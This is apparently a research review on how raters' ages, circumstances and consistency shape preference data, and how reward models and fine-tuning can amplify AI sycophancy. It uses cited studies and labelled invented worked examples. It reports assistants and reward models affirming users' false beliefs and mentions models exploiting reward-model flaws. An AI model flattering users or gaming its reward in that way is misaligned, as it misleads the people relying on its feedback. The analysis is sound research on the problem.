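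Vulnerable people may get more validation because of what they talk about, so this finding does not show that they prefer it. The researchers flagged about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software, and someone going through a divorce is more likely to be discussing a relationship than software. The same kind of AI model also judged vulnerability and risk from the same text, so a single misreading could affect both.

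*Who's in Charge?* also covers more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Signs of vulnerability became substantially more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have grown more willing to disclose their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. As models improved, users may also have had fewer basic failures to complain about, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated. The circumstances behind a set of ratings can therefore change within a year, even if the raters' ages stay the same.

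Comforting someone can also require disagreeing with them. Suppose a man whose wife has just died tells an assistant that she would be alive if he had called a doctor sooner. An affirming response would agree that he was to blame, while a comforting one would question that belief and so challenge him, however gently. If grieving people rate such comforting answers highly, a researcher who equates comfort with agreement will wrongly conclude that they prefer to be affirmed. None of these studies reports bereaved people's ratings separately.

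### The subject of the conversation

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows how much Claude's behaviour varies with the subject. From a sample of a million conversations in March and April 2026, the company picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. An automatic grader then checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position under pressure, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

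Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships (21%, compared with an average of 15% for other subjects). Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

Pushback probably explains little of the difference between subjects, though. The published figures imply that Claude was sycophantic in about 7% of conversations outside relationships, 18 percentage points below the rate for relationships. If pushback raises the rate by 9 points wherever it occurs, six more conversations with pushback in every hundred would raise the overall rate by only about half a point. Pushback could matter more if Claude gives way more easily in conversations about relationships. Anthropic also points out that Claude hears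 only one side of the story in these conversations, which makes it harder to stay neutral.

These figures measure Claude's behaviour, not users' preferences. Pushback is a hint that a user disliked an answer, but he might push back because Claude criticised him, misunderstood the facts or flattered him too much. The results are not broken down by age.

Evidence from ratings is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters leaned towards agreement more than usual when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, but Community Alignment raters did not. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, preferences did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.14). However, the 500 participants were spread over about 11 topics, with roughly 45 people each, so the experiment could have missed differences. All of them also discussed personal situations, so it can't show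 whether people want more affirmation about a marriage than about a spreadsheet.

If preferences vary by topic, differences in what people talk about could look like differences between ages. In the following invented example, people of every age prefer the affirming answer in 65% of relationship chats and 45% of work chats. The age groups differ only in how they divide their chats between the two topics.

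| | Relationship chats | Work chats | Prefer affirmation overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger users | 60% of their chats | 40% of their chats | 57% |
| Older users | 20% of their chats | 80% of their chats | 49% |

The younger group's figure is 0.60 × 65% + 0.40 × 45% = 57%, and the older group's is 0.20 × 65% + 0.80 × 45% = 49%. A developer who saw only the last column would find an eight-point age gap, although age has no effect on what anyone prefers. The totals can also hide a difference in the opposite direction. If older people preferred affirmation slightly more than younger people did in both kinds of chat, at 68% for relationships and 48% for work, their overall figure would still be only 52%, below the younger group's 57%.

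Age groups probably split their chats differently among subjects, since younger chatbot users are much more likely than older ones to seek emotional support. The size of any resulting gap in ratings is unknown, because nobody has published ratings broken down by both age and subject.

A researcher would need to know the subject of each rated conversation and the rater's age to separate the two explanations. She could then compare ages within each subject, or recalculate both groups' totals as if they had the same mix of chats. In the invented example, an even split between relationships and work would remove the age gap, putting both groups at 55%. In real data, broad subject labels might not fully solve the problem, because a 22-year-old's relationship chats may be about a break-up and a 70-year-old's about a son who never calls, and people may want different answers to each.

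An experiment could go further by assigning the topics people discuss. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had 981 people hold daily conversations with an AI that were personal, non-personal or open-ended. People became more inclined to take personal issues to an AI rather than a human, but only when the conversations turned personal. The study compared AI with people, not affirmation with challenge, but researchers could use the same design to show young and old participants an affirming and a challenging answer on each topic. People assigned to discuss a quarrel they aren't having may not care much which answer they get, so ratings of real conversations would still be useful as a check.

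The distinction between circumstances and age matters for training because a standard reward model takes the request as input along with the answer. If people of all ages want more affirmation about relationships than about work, the model can learn that from their combined ratings without data on their ages. It can also learn to use some signs of experience or distress, such as a user writing that she is new to programming or has just lost her job. It can't do the same for age unless the user's words reveal it.

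## Who supplies the ratings, and whether their age shows

Developers seldom publish the ages of the people whose ratings train their assistants. The rater pools that outsiders can examine consist of adults and contain little information about people over 65. In the largest comparison by age, younger and older people favoured different models, but nobody has tested whether affirmation was the reason. Studies of tone, harm and offence mostly found that age made little or no difference.

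### Hired raters, panels and users

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the ages of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey. Fourteen were under 35, one was over 54, and nobody was 65 or older. The group is too small and the survey too old to describe the raters of 2026, but it suggests that almost no older people helped train an influential model.

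Large companies now often hire raters through outside firms. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that the datasets available to outsiders typically contain the request, the answers, the rater's choice and often the time, but don't reliably identify the rater. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on ratings.) An outsider therefore can't tell whether two choices came from the same person, or how old the rater was.

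Researchers more often recruit panels of paid participants, who describe themselves in a questionnaire. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 adults through Prolific in late 2023. In the United Kingdom and the United States, they aimed for samples of at least 300 people that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and came fairly close. Elsewhere they balanced the samples by gender where they could, so the mix of ages depended largely on who uses Prolific.

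Before talking to any models, PRISM participants also rated how important certain qualities were in an AI, such as being factual or creative. Afterwards they explained what had mattered in their choice of reply, and these explanations correlated only weakly with their earlier ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversations, the models or the task design may have contributed to the mismatch.

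For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to requests where the best response is a matter of opinion. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI says the group varied in age, but it analyzed the views participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. It used the results to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, rather than to train a reward model.

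The same people supplied the material for a dataset that records why someone prefers an answer, which ordinary ratings don't. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants scored possible criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and added their own. In one invented request, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. Some criteria called for a clear moral objection, while another called for a neutral tone that neither scolded nor applauded him. A study of age would need to separate disagreement from tone in this way. Hitzig and colleagues report no comparison by age, and making one would require combining many requests, since each had only about 17 participants.

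We know least about the ordinary users who rate answers with a thumbs up or down or a vote. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) point out in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* that voters in Chatbot Arena are anonymous and choose whether to take part. The survey by Gottfried and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many chatbot users in general are older. People aged 65 and over make up a little under a quarter of American adults, but only 23% of that age group use chatbots, so they account for about one in nine adult users. They would supply the same share of ratings only if they used chatbots and rated answers as often as other users.

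Hired raters and users also have different tasks. Anthropic asked the crowdworkers behind its public dataset to choose as if they had written the request themselves, whereas Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when the user's claim had more serious consequences, the lean towards agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points among the voters but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points among the crowdworkers. People may want support most when their own affairs are at stake and be more careful with a stranger's, although the two groups also judged different requests. If a company's hired raters were younger than its users, someone comparing the two groups could easily mistake the effect of their different tasks for an effect of age.

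None of these panels includes children or teenagers, though young users can influence training if the developer keeps their clicks. Judging by figures from McClain and colleagues, about six in ten American teenagers use chatbots. A developer could therefore serve millions of 15-year-olds with an assistant that learned how to give feedback entirely from adults.

### Ratings compared by age

Four studies compare ratings by the rater's age. Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom chat with two unnamed models at once and pick the better one. *HumT DumT* (2025) used the PRISM ratings and others to test whether people like replies that sound human. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues asked 637 people how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images for the DIVE dataset. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language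 Model Alignment*, presented at a 2026 conference, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate written answers to requests involving gender.

| Study | What people judged | Difference by age |
|---|---|---|
| Petrova and colleagues | Which of two models was better | Rankings of models differed |
| *HumT DumT* | Replies that sounded more or less human | None that was significant |
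| Rastogi and colleagues | Harm in images | Significant but tiny |
| Ali and colleagues | Toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities | Lower helpfulness ratings at ages 51–60 |

None of the studies compared affirming answers with challenging ones. The study by Petrova and colleagues comes closest to ordinary use, because participants chose their own topics and talked for at least three turns with two models, which received the same messages. The researchers ranked 28 models within each age group. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for political affiliation. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

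Many of the 28 models had very similar scores, so a slight change in taste could move a model several places. But chance would also shuffle the rankings by ethnicity and politics, and those shifted less, which suggests that at least part of the age difference is real. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to such panels, but they have released their data for others to check.

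Affirmation is only one of many possible reasons for the difference. Magistral Medium ranked second overall for how smoothly it interacted, but seventh for reasoning and twelfth for trust. One model's results are weak evidence that younger people prefer a pleasant conversation to a sound one. Nearly three quarters of the conversations were requests for information, and only 10.5% were requests for personal advice. Participants also picked their own topics, so older and younger people may have tested the models on different things.

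Researchers could use the same data to check whether people of different ages are equally likely to choose the more affirming answer. They would first need to grade how far each answer agreed with the user, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did. The dataset has about 2,500 conversations seeking personal advice, which, if divided evenly among three age groups, would give a margin of error of nearly 7 points on the difference between any two groups. The overall lean towards agreement in Chatbot Arena was only 8.6 points, so the test would reveal an age difference only if it were very large.

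*HumT DumT* found that people slightly preferred replies that sounded less human, and that none of the personal characteristics it tested in PRISM, including age, significantly changed this preference. This is weak evidence about whether people of different ages want to be affirmed or challenged, because a reply that sounds human can still challenge the user.

In DIVE, the youngest raters (aged 18 to 27) and the oldest (44 and over) judged harm almost identically. A randomly chosen rating from the youngest group had a 0.503 chance of being higher than one from the oldest, where 0.5 would mean no difference. This result was statistically significant only because there were about 32,000 ratings. Gender and ethnicity mattered more, and the same measure reached 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters.

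Age did seem to matter in combination with ethnicity. Rastogi and colleagues divided how much members of a group agreed with each other by how much they agreed with everyone else. The ratio was about 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27 and 1.3 for those aged 28 to 43, but only 1.06 for those aged 44 and over. Younger Black raters shared a view of these images that older Black raters did not clearly share, and comparing average ratings by age alone would not show this. Similarly, age might affect the desire for affirmation only among people in certain circumstances. But the images were chosen to provoke disagreement about violence, sex and prejudice, so the specific pattern can't be generalized to feedback.

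Ali and colleagues report that people aged 51 to 60 found the answers 40.6% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did. Given the statistical method, this probably means that the older group's odds of giving a higher rating were 40.6% lower, not that their average score was. The figure measures how strictly the two groups rated, not whether they preferred different kinds of answers. Cheng and colleagues did not find that older people rated more strictly, so the lower ratings in Ali and colleagues' study may have been a reaction to its particular answers, which came from a small model without safety filters.

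Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned models on ratings from one social group at a time. The models trained on women's and men's ratings differed by 3.4 percentage points on the toxicity measure. On emotional awareness, the models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings differed by 5.0 points, and those trained on white and Black raters' ratings differed by 4.7. This confirms that the choice of raters can affect a model's behaviour. However, the researchers did not train models on different age groups, because age had affected only the helpfulness ratings and they were studying toxicity and emotional awareness.

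Age made the most difference in the study where people brought their own topics and judged whole conversations. It made little difference where researchers chose the material and asked about harm or toxicity. The results may differ partly because the topics did, and partly because people can agree on what is offensive while disagreeing about what makes a good conversation. The age groups are also broad. The oldest group starts at 55 in one study and at 44 in another, so the second study can put a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old in the same group.

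### A rater's age and a rater's record

A developer might hope to use a person's age to predict which answers they will like. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this idea on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans. The raters had judged how offensive, polite, intimate or positive texts were, or whether a conversation with a chatbot was safe. The researchers trained a language model to predict each person's rating. One version received only the text, and another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education. A third received the text and the rater's identification number, which let it learn from that person's other ratings.

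When the model had already seen some of a person's ratings, the personal details somewhat improved its predictions of the rest. The identification number improved them much more, and adding the details as well brought no further benefit. For people whose ratings the model had never seen, the details hardly helped.

Orlikowski and colleagues explain why the details had seemed useful. If only one rater was a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identified her as well as an ID number would. Predictions improved most for people with unique profiles and did not consistently improve for people with common ones. The model had mostly learned to recognise individuals rather than what people of a given age or education tend to think.

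Ali and colleagues' data also suggest that people in the same group differ widely. When raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning judged toxicity, their agreement scored between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. If preferences for feedback vary as much, ten of the candle-shop owner's earlier choices would be a better guide to what he wants than his age, 66. This is an extrapolation, because the tasks did not include choosing between affirming and challenging answers.

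Raters' ages can affect training even when age is nearly useless for predicting what an individual prefers. Suppose that 60% of younger raters and 50% of older raters pick the affirming answer, and that the two groups are equally large. Always guessing "affirming" is right 55% of the time. Knowing each rater's age doesn't improve on this, because "affirming" is still the best guess for a younger rater and either guess is right half the time for an older one. Yet a reward model trained only on the younger group would learn that people favour affirmation, while one trained only on the older group would not. *Beyond Demographics* is therefore a good reason not to infer one person's preference from their age, but it doesn't show that the mix of ages in a rater pool is unimportant.

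### When the same rater answers differently

Any comparison by age assumes that people's ratings reflect what they really prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between two answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 68.0% of the time.

One would expect that result if people picked their real favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. At that rate, a true difference of ten points between age groups would appear as only six, and researchers would need nearly three times as many ratings to detect it. This is a rough guide, because there were only ten people and they could rate the answers about the same. The answers also differed in how they used stored information about the user, not in how far they agreed with him.

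Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people in PRISM who had scored identical or nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers argue that people often have no real opinion about such a reply but give a score because the task requires one.

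Raters also changed their minds about replies that could reasonably be judged in more than one way. Asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, the assistant gave a neutral reply that the same person scored 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind at the time. If that is common, ratings of neutral replies will be especially inconsistent, and those ratings are needed to distinguish a wish for affirmation from a dislike of criticism. The scores may exaggerate the problem, though, because PRISM participants often saw several replies at once, and a reply could have scored higher simply because the others were worse.

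In a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Excluding them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The less consistent raters therefore skewed the results in one direction as well as adding random error. It is unknown whether they also tend to prefer affirming answers.

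Age did not predict inconsistency in those harm ratings. The estimated effect per year of age was zero to three decimal places, with a standard error of 0.001. That is compatible with a change of up to roughly 0.1 in either direction over 40 years. On this measure, 1 means that a person's ratings of similar requests varied as much as their ratings of unrelated ones. This is reasonable evidence that older people are not much less consistent when they judge harm, but nobody has repeated the test with feedback on a plan or a quarrel.

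If one age group rated less consistently than the others, the ratings could show a difference in preferences that doesn't exist, or hide one that does. The following figures are invented.

| | Really prefer the affirming answer | Pick their real favourite | Choose the affirming answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False difference** | | | |
| Younger raters | 70% | 90% of the time | 66% |
| Older raters | 70% | 70% of the time | 58% |
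| **Hidden difference** | | | |
| Younger raters | 60% | 90% of the time | 58% |
| Older raters | 70% | 70% of the time | 58% |

In the first pair of rows, both groups have the same preferences, but the older raters' mistakes move their result closer to 50%. In the second pair, older raters like affirmation more than younger raters do, but their mistakes completely hide the difference.

The only sign of such a difference is small. Petrova and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 34 declared a tie in 9.7% of comparisons and people aged 55 and over in 12.5%. If both groups had been forced to pick an answer, had picked at random in those ties, and had preferred the affirming answer in 65% of the other comparisons, the rates at which they chose it would differ by less than half a percentage point.

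Working conditions could bias ratings even if every rater were normally consistent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under prolonged strain, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm all day, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation. They have not yet tested this hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and little is known about people who compare an assistant's answers. But the proposal directly concerns affirmation, unlike the research on harm and offence.

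A larger pool would not remove this bias. In one of their examples, strain affects 20% of ratings and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. This raises the validating answer's share of all ratings by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, whatever the size of the pool. Raters who share an office, a schedule and a supervisor may also shift in the same direction. If 1,000 raters worked in teams of 200 and the correlation between ratings within each team were 0.1, their ratings would be only as informative as those of about 48 independent people.

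If a company's younger raters worked under heavy strain for a contractor while its older raters came from a volunteer panel, the younger group might choose validating answers more often because of the job. An analyst who knew only the raters' ages would mistakenly attribute the difference to young people wanting more affirmation.

Developers could check for both problems fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5% to 8% of each rater's items be repeats, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. A developer who also recorded raters' ages and working conditions could see whether one age group was less consistent, and whether the same people chose affirming answers more often after a hard week.

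## What happens when everyone's ratings are merged

When a developer merges ratings from people of all ages, the mix of ages can determine whether an assistant learns to affirm people or challenge them, but only if most younger raters and most older raters prefer opposite kinds of answer. This follows from the mathematics of training, but no study has found such a split between age groups. Researchers have measured a lean towards agreement in some reward models, but nobody has yet varied the raters' ages and checked how the resulting assistant gives feedback.

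### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It uses the scores of two answers to predict how often raters will pick one over the other:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same request, such as an affirming and a challenging reply to the candle plan. P(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The rewards r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives the two answers. The constant e is about 2.718. Raising e to the power of a score gives a positive number even if the score is negative, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities of picking A and B add up to 1.

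If both answers have the same score, the formula predicts an even split. It predicts that raters will pick A 73% of the time if A scores one point higher, and 88% of the time if A scores two points higher. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of 1 and 0. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can reveal only these gaps, and that a single score means little on its own.

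In training, the developer knows the choices and needs the scores, so the formula has to run backwards. If a share s of raters picks A, the gap that fits their choices best is

Δ = r(A) − r(B) = ln(s / (1 − s))

where ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses raising e to a power. The gap is positive if more than half of the raters pick A and negative if fewer than half do. A real reward model learns from many requests at once and won't match every pair exactly.

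### Mixing younger and older raters

Suppose younger raters pick the affirming reply to the candle plan 65% of the time and older raters pick it 40% of the time. These figures are invented. In a pool that is 80% young, raters pick the affirming reply 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60% of the time, which gives a reward gap of ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. The table also shows an even pool and one that is 80% old.

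| Rater pool | Picks of the affirming answer | Reward gap (Δ) | Affirming answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% young | 60% | 0.41 | 84% |
| Half young, half old | 52.5% | 0.10 | 60% |
| 80% old | 45% | −0.20 | 31% |

The last column depends on one more feature of preference fine-tuning. Besides rewarding high-scoring answers, the developer usually penalises the assistant for moving too far from the way it wrote before. Without that penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the assistant can exploit flaws in the reward model instead of getting better. If there are only two answers to choose from, the best compromise between score and penalty is

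new share = p × e^(βΔ) / (p × e^(βΔ) + 1 − p)

Here p is the share of affirming answers before training, Δ is the reward gap, and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. The table assumes p = 0.5 and β = 4. For the mostly young pool, e^(βΔ) is about 5.06, so the share after training is 0.5 × 5.06 / (0.5 × 5.06 + 0.5), or 84%. The formula is proved for ideal training, which real training only approximates.

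The assistant goes from affirming the candle man 84% of the time to 31%, even though nobody in this example changes their mind. The direction reverses when young people make up 40% of the pool, because the raters are then evenly split.

Now suppose the two groups are closer, with younger raters picking the affirming answer 60% of the time and older raters 55%. The mostly young pool then picks it 59% of the time, the even pool 57.5% and the mostly old pool 56%. After the same training, the assistant affirms in 81%, 77% and 72% of its answers. The age mix still has some effect, but it can change which kind of answer the assistant favors only if the groups fall on opposite sides of 50%. Here both are above 50%, so any average of them is too.

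The existing evidence doesn't show that older raters prefer to be challenged. The age trend in Cheng and colleagues' study of imagined quarrels is imprecise, but taken at face value it implies that 65-year-olds have no preference either way and would pick the affirming answer about half the time. Adding older raters would then weaken the overall preference for affirmation but not reverse it.

Older people may also be too few to shift the result much. They make up roughly one in nine adult chatbot users in the United States. If they made up the same share of raters, the original invented preferences of 65% and 40% would produce an assistant that affirms 88% of the time. Doubling their share of raters would lower this only to 82%.

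### How training exaggerates the split

In the mostly young pool, 60% of choices became 84% of answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show when that kind of exaggeration occurs. With two possible answers, the assistant reproduces the raters' split exactly if β is 1 and it was equally likely to give either answer before training. The three pools would then produce 60%, 52.5% and 45% affirming answers. (Xiao and colleagues define β the other way round, so that a larger value means a weaker push, but the two definitions agree at 1.)

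At the other extreme, a developer might drop the penalty and train only for a high score. If 51% of raters preferred one answer, the highest-scoring assistant would always give it, and the other 49% would have no influence. Xiao and colleagues call the near-total loss of a minority's view "preference collapse".

The result also depends on the assistant's earlier habits. Language models tend to affirm by default, so p may be well above one half. If the assistant already affirmed the candle man 80% of the time, training on the mostly young pool's ratings would raise this to 95%, and training on the mostly old pool's would lower it to 64%. An assistant could therefore keep affirming people most of the time even if its raters, on balance, preferred to be challenged.

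Xiao and colleagues found that, in two small language models, the starting model often gave one of two answers a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model was less lopsided. They suspect that answer length is part of the reason. A model's probability of writing a text is the product of its probabilities for each successive piece, so any particular long answer is very unlikely. These probabilities are for specific wordings, so they don't show how strongly a model favours affirming answers as a group.

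If a developer collects several ratings of each pair and keeps only the majority verdict, the gap between pools can widen further. With five raters per pair, a pool that picks the affirming answer 60% of the time will produce affirming verdicts in 68% of cases, and a pool at 45% will produce them in 41%. After the same training as before, with p = 0.5 and β = 4, the model gives affirming answers 96% of the time with the first pool's verdicts and 18% with the second's, compared with 84% and 31% when the developer keeps every rating.

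Ali and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the toxicity of models' answers about 53% more when they kept every rating than when they used majority verdicts. Training only on answers that all raters had scored the same did much worse than either. Changing the raters' gender made less difference, which shows that the method of merging can matter as much as who is in the pool. The results don't show whether majority verdicts make an assistant more affirming.

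### When training increases sycophancy

The two-answer formula assumes that every affirming answer has the same score. An assistant could affirm the candle plan in thousands of ways, some of which raters would like much more than others. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result that allows for this:

change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

A is 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, r is the answer's reward, and β is again how hard training pushes toward higher reward. Each answer has a weight of e^(βr). Cov is the covariance between A and this weight, and Z is the average weight, both calculated over the answers the assistant would have written before training. Agreement therefore grows if agreeing answers have a larger average weight than other answers, and shrinks if they have a smaller one.

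For a yes-or-no property, the covariance equals p(1 − p) multiplied by the difference in average weight between agreeing answers and the rest. In the mostly young pool, that gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (5.06 − 1) / 3.03, or about 0.34, which is the rise from 50% to 84%.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the assistant almost always does the same thing. If it had affirmed the candle man only 1% of the time before training, the same reward gap would raise that rate to about 5%. Merged ratings should therefore do the least damage where the assistant reliably corrects a mistake, such as forgetting the rent. They can do more damage on a question like whether to quit a job, where the assistant might either affirm or challenge the user.

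Because e^(βr) grows quickly, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while one correction in ten scores 3 and the rest score 0. Agreeing answers score higher on average, and gentle training (β = 0.5) raises their share from 50% to 55%. But with β = 4, the few excellent corrections make agreement almost disappear, although a developer who compared only average scores would expect it to increase.

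For gentle training, the averages are enough, and Shapira and colleagues trace them to the raters' choices. Only mixed pairs matter, in which one answer agrees with the user's mistaken belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, the researchers use the same logarithm as before to convert the share of raters who would pick the agreeing answer into a gap. The average gap is the mixed-pair bias statistic. If it is positive, the reward model favours agreement on that request, and gentle training increases sycophancy.

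The sign of this statistic can be the opposite of what a simple majority would suggest. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time, raters pick the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed pairs overall. But the average gap is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so gentle training would slightly reduce agreement.

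The proof assumes that raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula. A mixture of younger and older raters usually won't fit it exactly, even if each group does on its own. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward model will still lean towards agreement if the statistic is positive and large enough compared with the formula's average error. If the statistic is positive but small, the reward model can lean the other way. So the theory is least reliable when the groups' preferences nearly cancel out, which is also when a small change in the age mix could reverse the result.

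### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues also measured the lean in three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions in which a user suggests an answer or doubts the assistant's reply. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate.

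The three reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They scored the corrections higher on most questions, so they hadn't learned a general rule that agreement is good. The share was similar across the models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

The reward models may have scored some agreeing answers higher because of their confident tone. The instructions for agreeing answers told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which may have made those answers sound more assured and encouraging. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so 30% to 40% may overstate how often the reward models favoured agreement itself.

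The reward model's lean did predict behaviour. The researchers had another model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The model writing the answers was also more sycophantic after preference fine-tuning than before it. None of these tests included the ages of the people whose ratings had trained the reward models.

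### A penalty for agreement

To stop training from increasing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level, and prove that this penalty changes the trained assistant as little as possible.

If the candle man's belief is false and the pool is mostly young, the penalty is 0.41, which cancels the reward gap, so the assistant keeps affirming him 50% of the time instead of 84%. With the even pool, the penalty is 0.10 and the share is also 50%. The mostly old pool needs no penalty, since training on its ratings already lowers the share to 31%. The penalty would make the age mix matter less, but the mix would still matter whenever one pool's ratings favoured correction.

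The penalty keeps sycophancy from increasing but doesn't reduce what was already there. An assistant that started out endorsing 80% of false beliefs would still endorse 80% of them. The developer also has to be able to tell that a belief is false and that the answer agrees with it. That is feasible for the claim that $2,400 covers a rent of $3,500. It is much harder for the claim that quitting is wise, or for a reply that never explicitly agrees but mentions only the plan's strengths.

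Shapira and colleagues did not train an assistant with their penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar signal from the reward and found less sycophancy when they picked the highest-scoring of several answers. It is still unclear how much such a penalty would reduce the usefulness gained from ratings in practice.

### People who rate answers to their own questions

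Raters might favour agreement out of kindness to the user, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the second reason makes ratings more sycophantic when users rate answers to their own questions, since the rater then always shares the user's view.

The data Bhattacharjee and colleagues reanalysed give it mixed support. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. Compared with Anthropic's crowdworkers, they leaned towards agreement slightly less overall but far more when the user's claim had serious consequences. The two groups also judged different requests.

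Raters' ages could also matter even if all age groups liked affirmation equally. If younger and older people hold different misconceptions, a reward model trained on one group's ratings could learn to go along with that group's mistakes and correct the other's, though nobody has tested this either.

### When the reward model can't see who is rating

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that influences people's ratings but is not among the reward model's inputs. A rater's age is one example, along with their mood and how they interpret the instructions.

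In one hypothetical example, a chatbot helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on everyone's ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This benefits the wealthier majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they may need to afford college.

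Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the other possible answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and raters who compare every pair of answers equally often.

The worked example had only two answers, so the one with the most votes won. With three answers, the result can be less intuitive. In another invented pool, 60% of raters are young and rank the affirming answer first, the neutral one second and the challenging one third. The other 40% are older and rank the neutral answer first, the challenging one second and the affirming one third. When comparing two answers, every rater always picks the one they rank higher.

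| | Against affirming | Against neutral | Against challenging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming answer wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Neutral answer wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Challenging answer wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives the neutral answer the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the affirming answer to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head. The neutral answer may be a sensible compromise here, because no rater ranks it last.

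But the result depends on which answers the developer shows to raters. Without the challenging answer, the affirming one would win by 60% to 40%. A group's preference for neutral answers can't affect the merged ratings much if raters mostly compare pairs of fairly agreeable answers.

Raters can also gain by misreporting what they like. If the younger raters in the example pretended to prefer the challenging answer to the neutral one, the neutral answer's average would fall to 40% and the affirming answer would rank first. Few people who click a thumbs-up are likely to plan this, but an organised group of raters could.

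### What paired choices leave out

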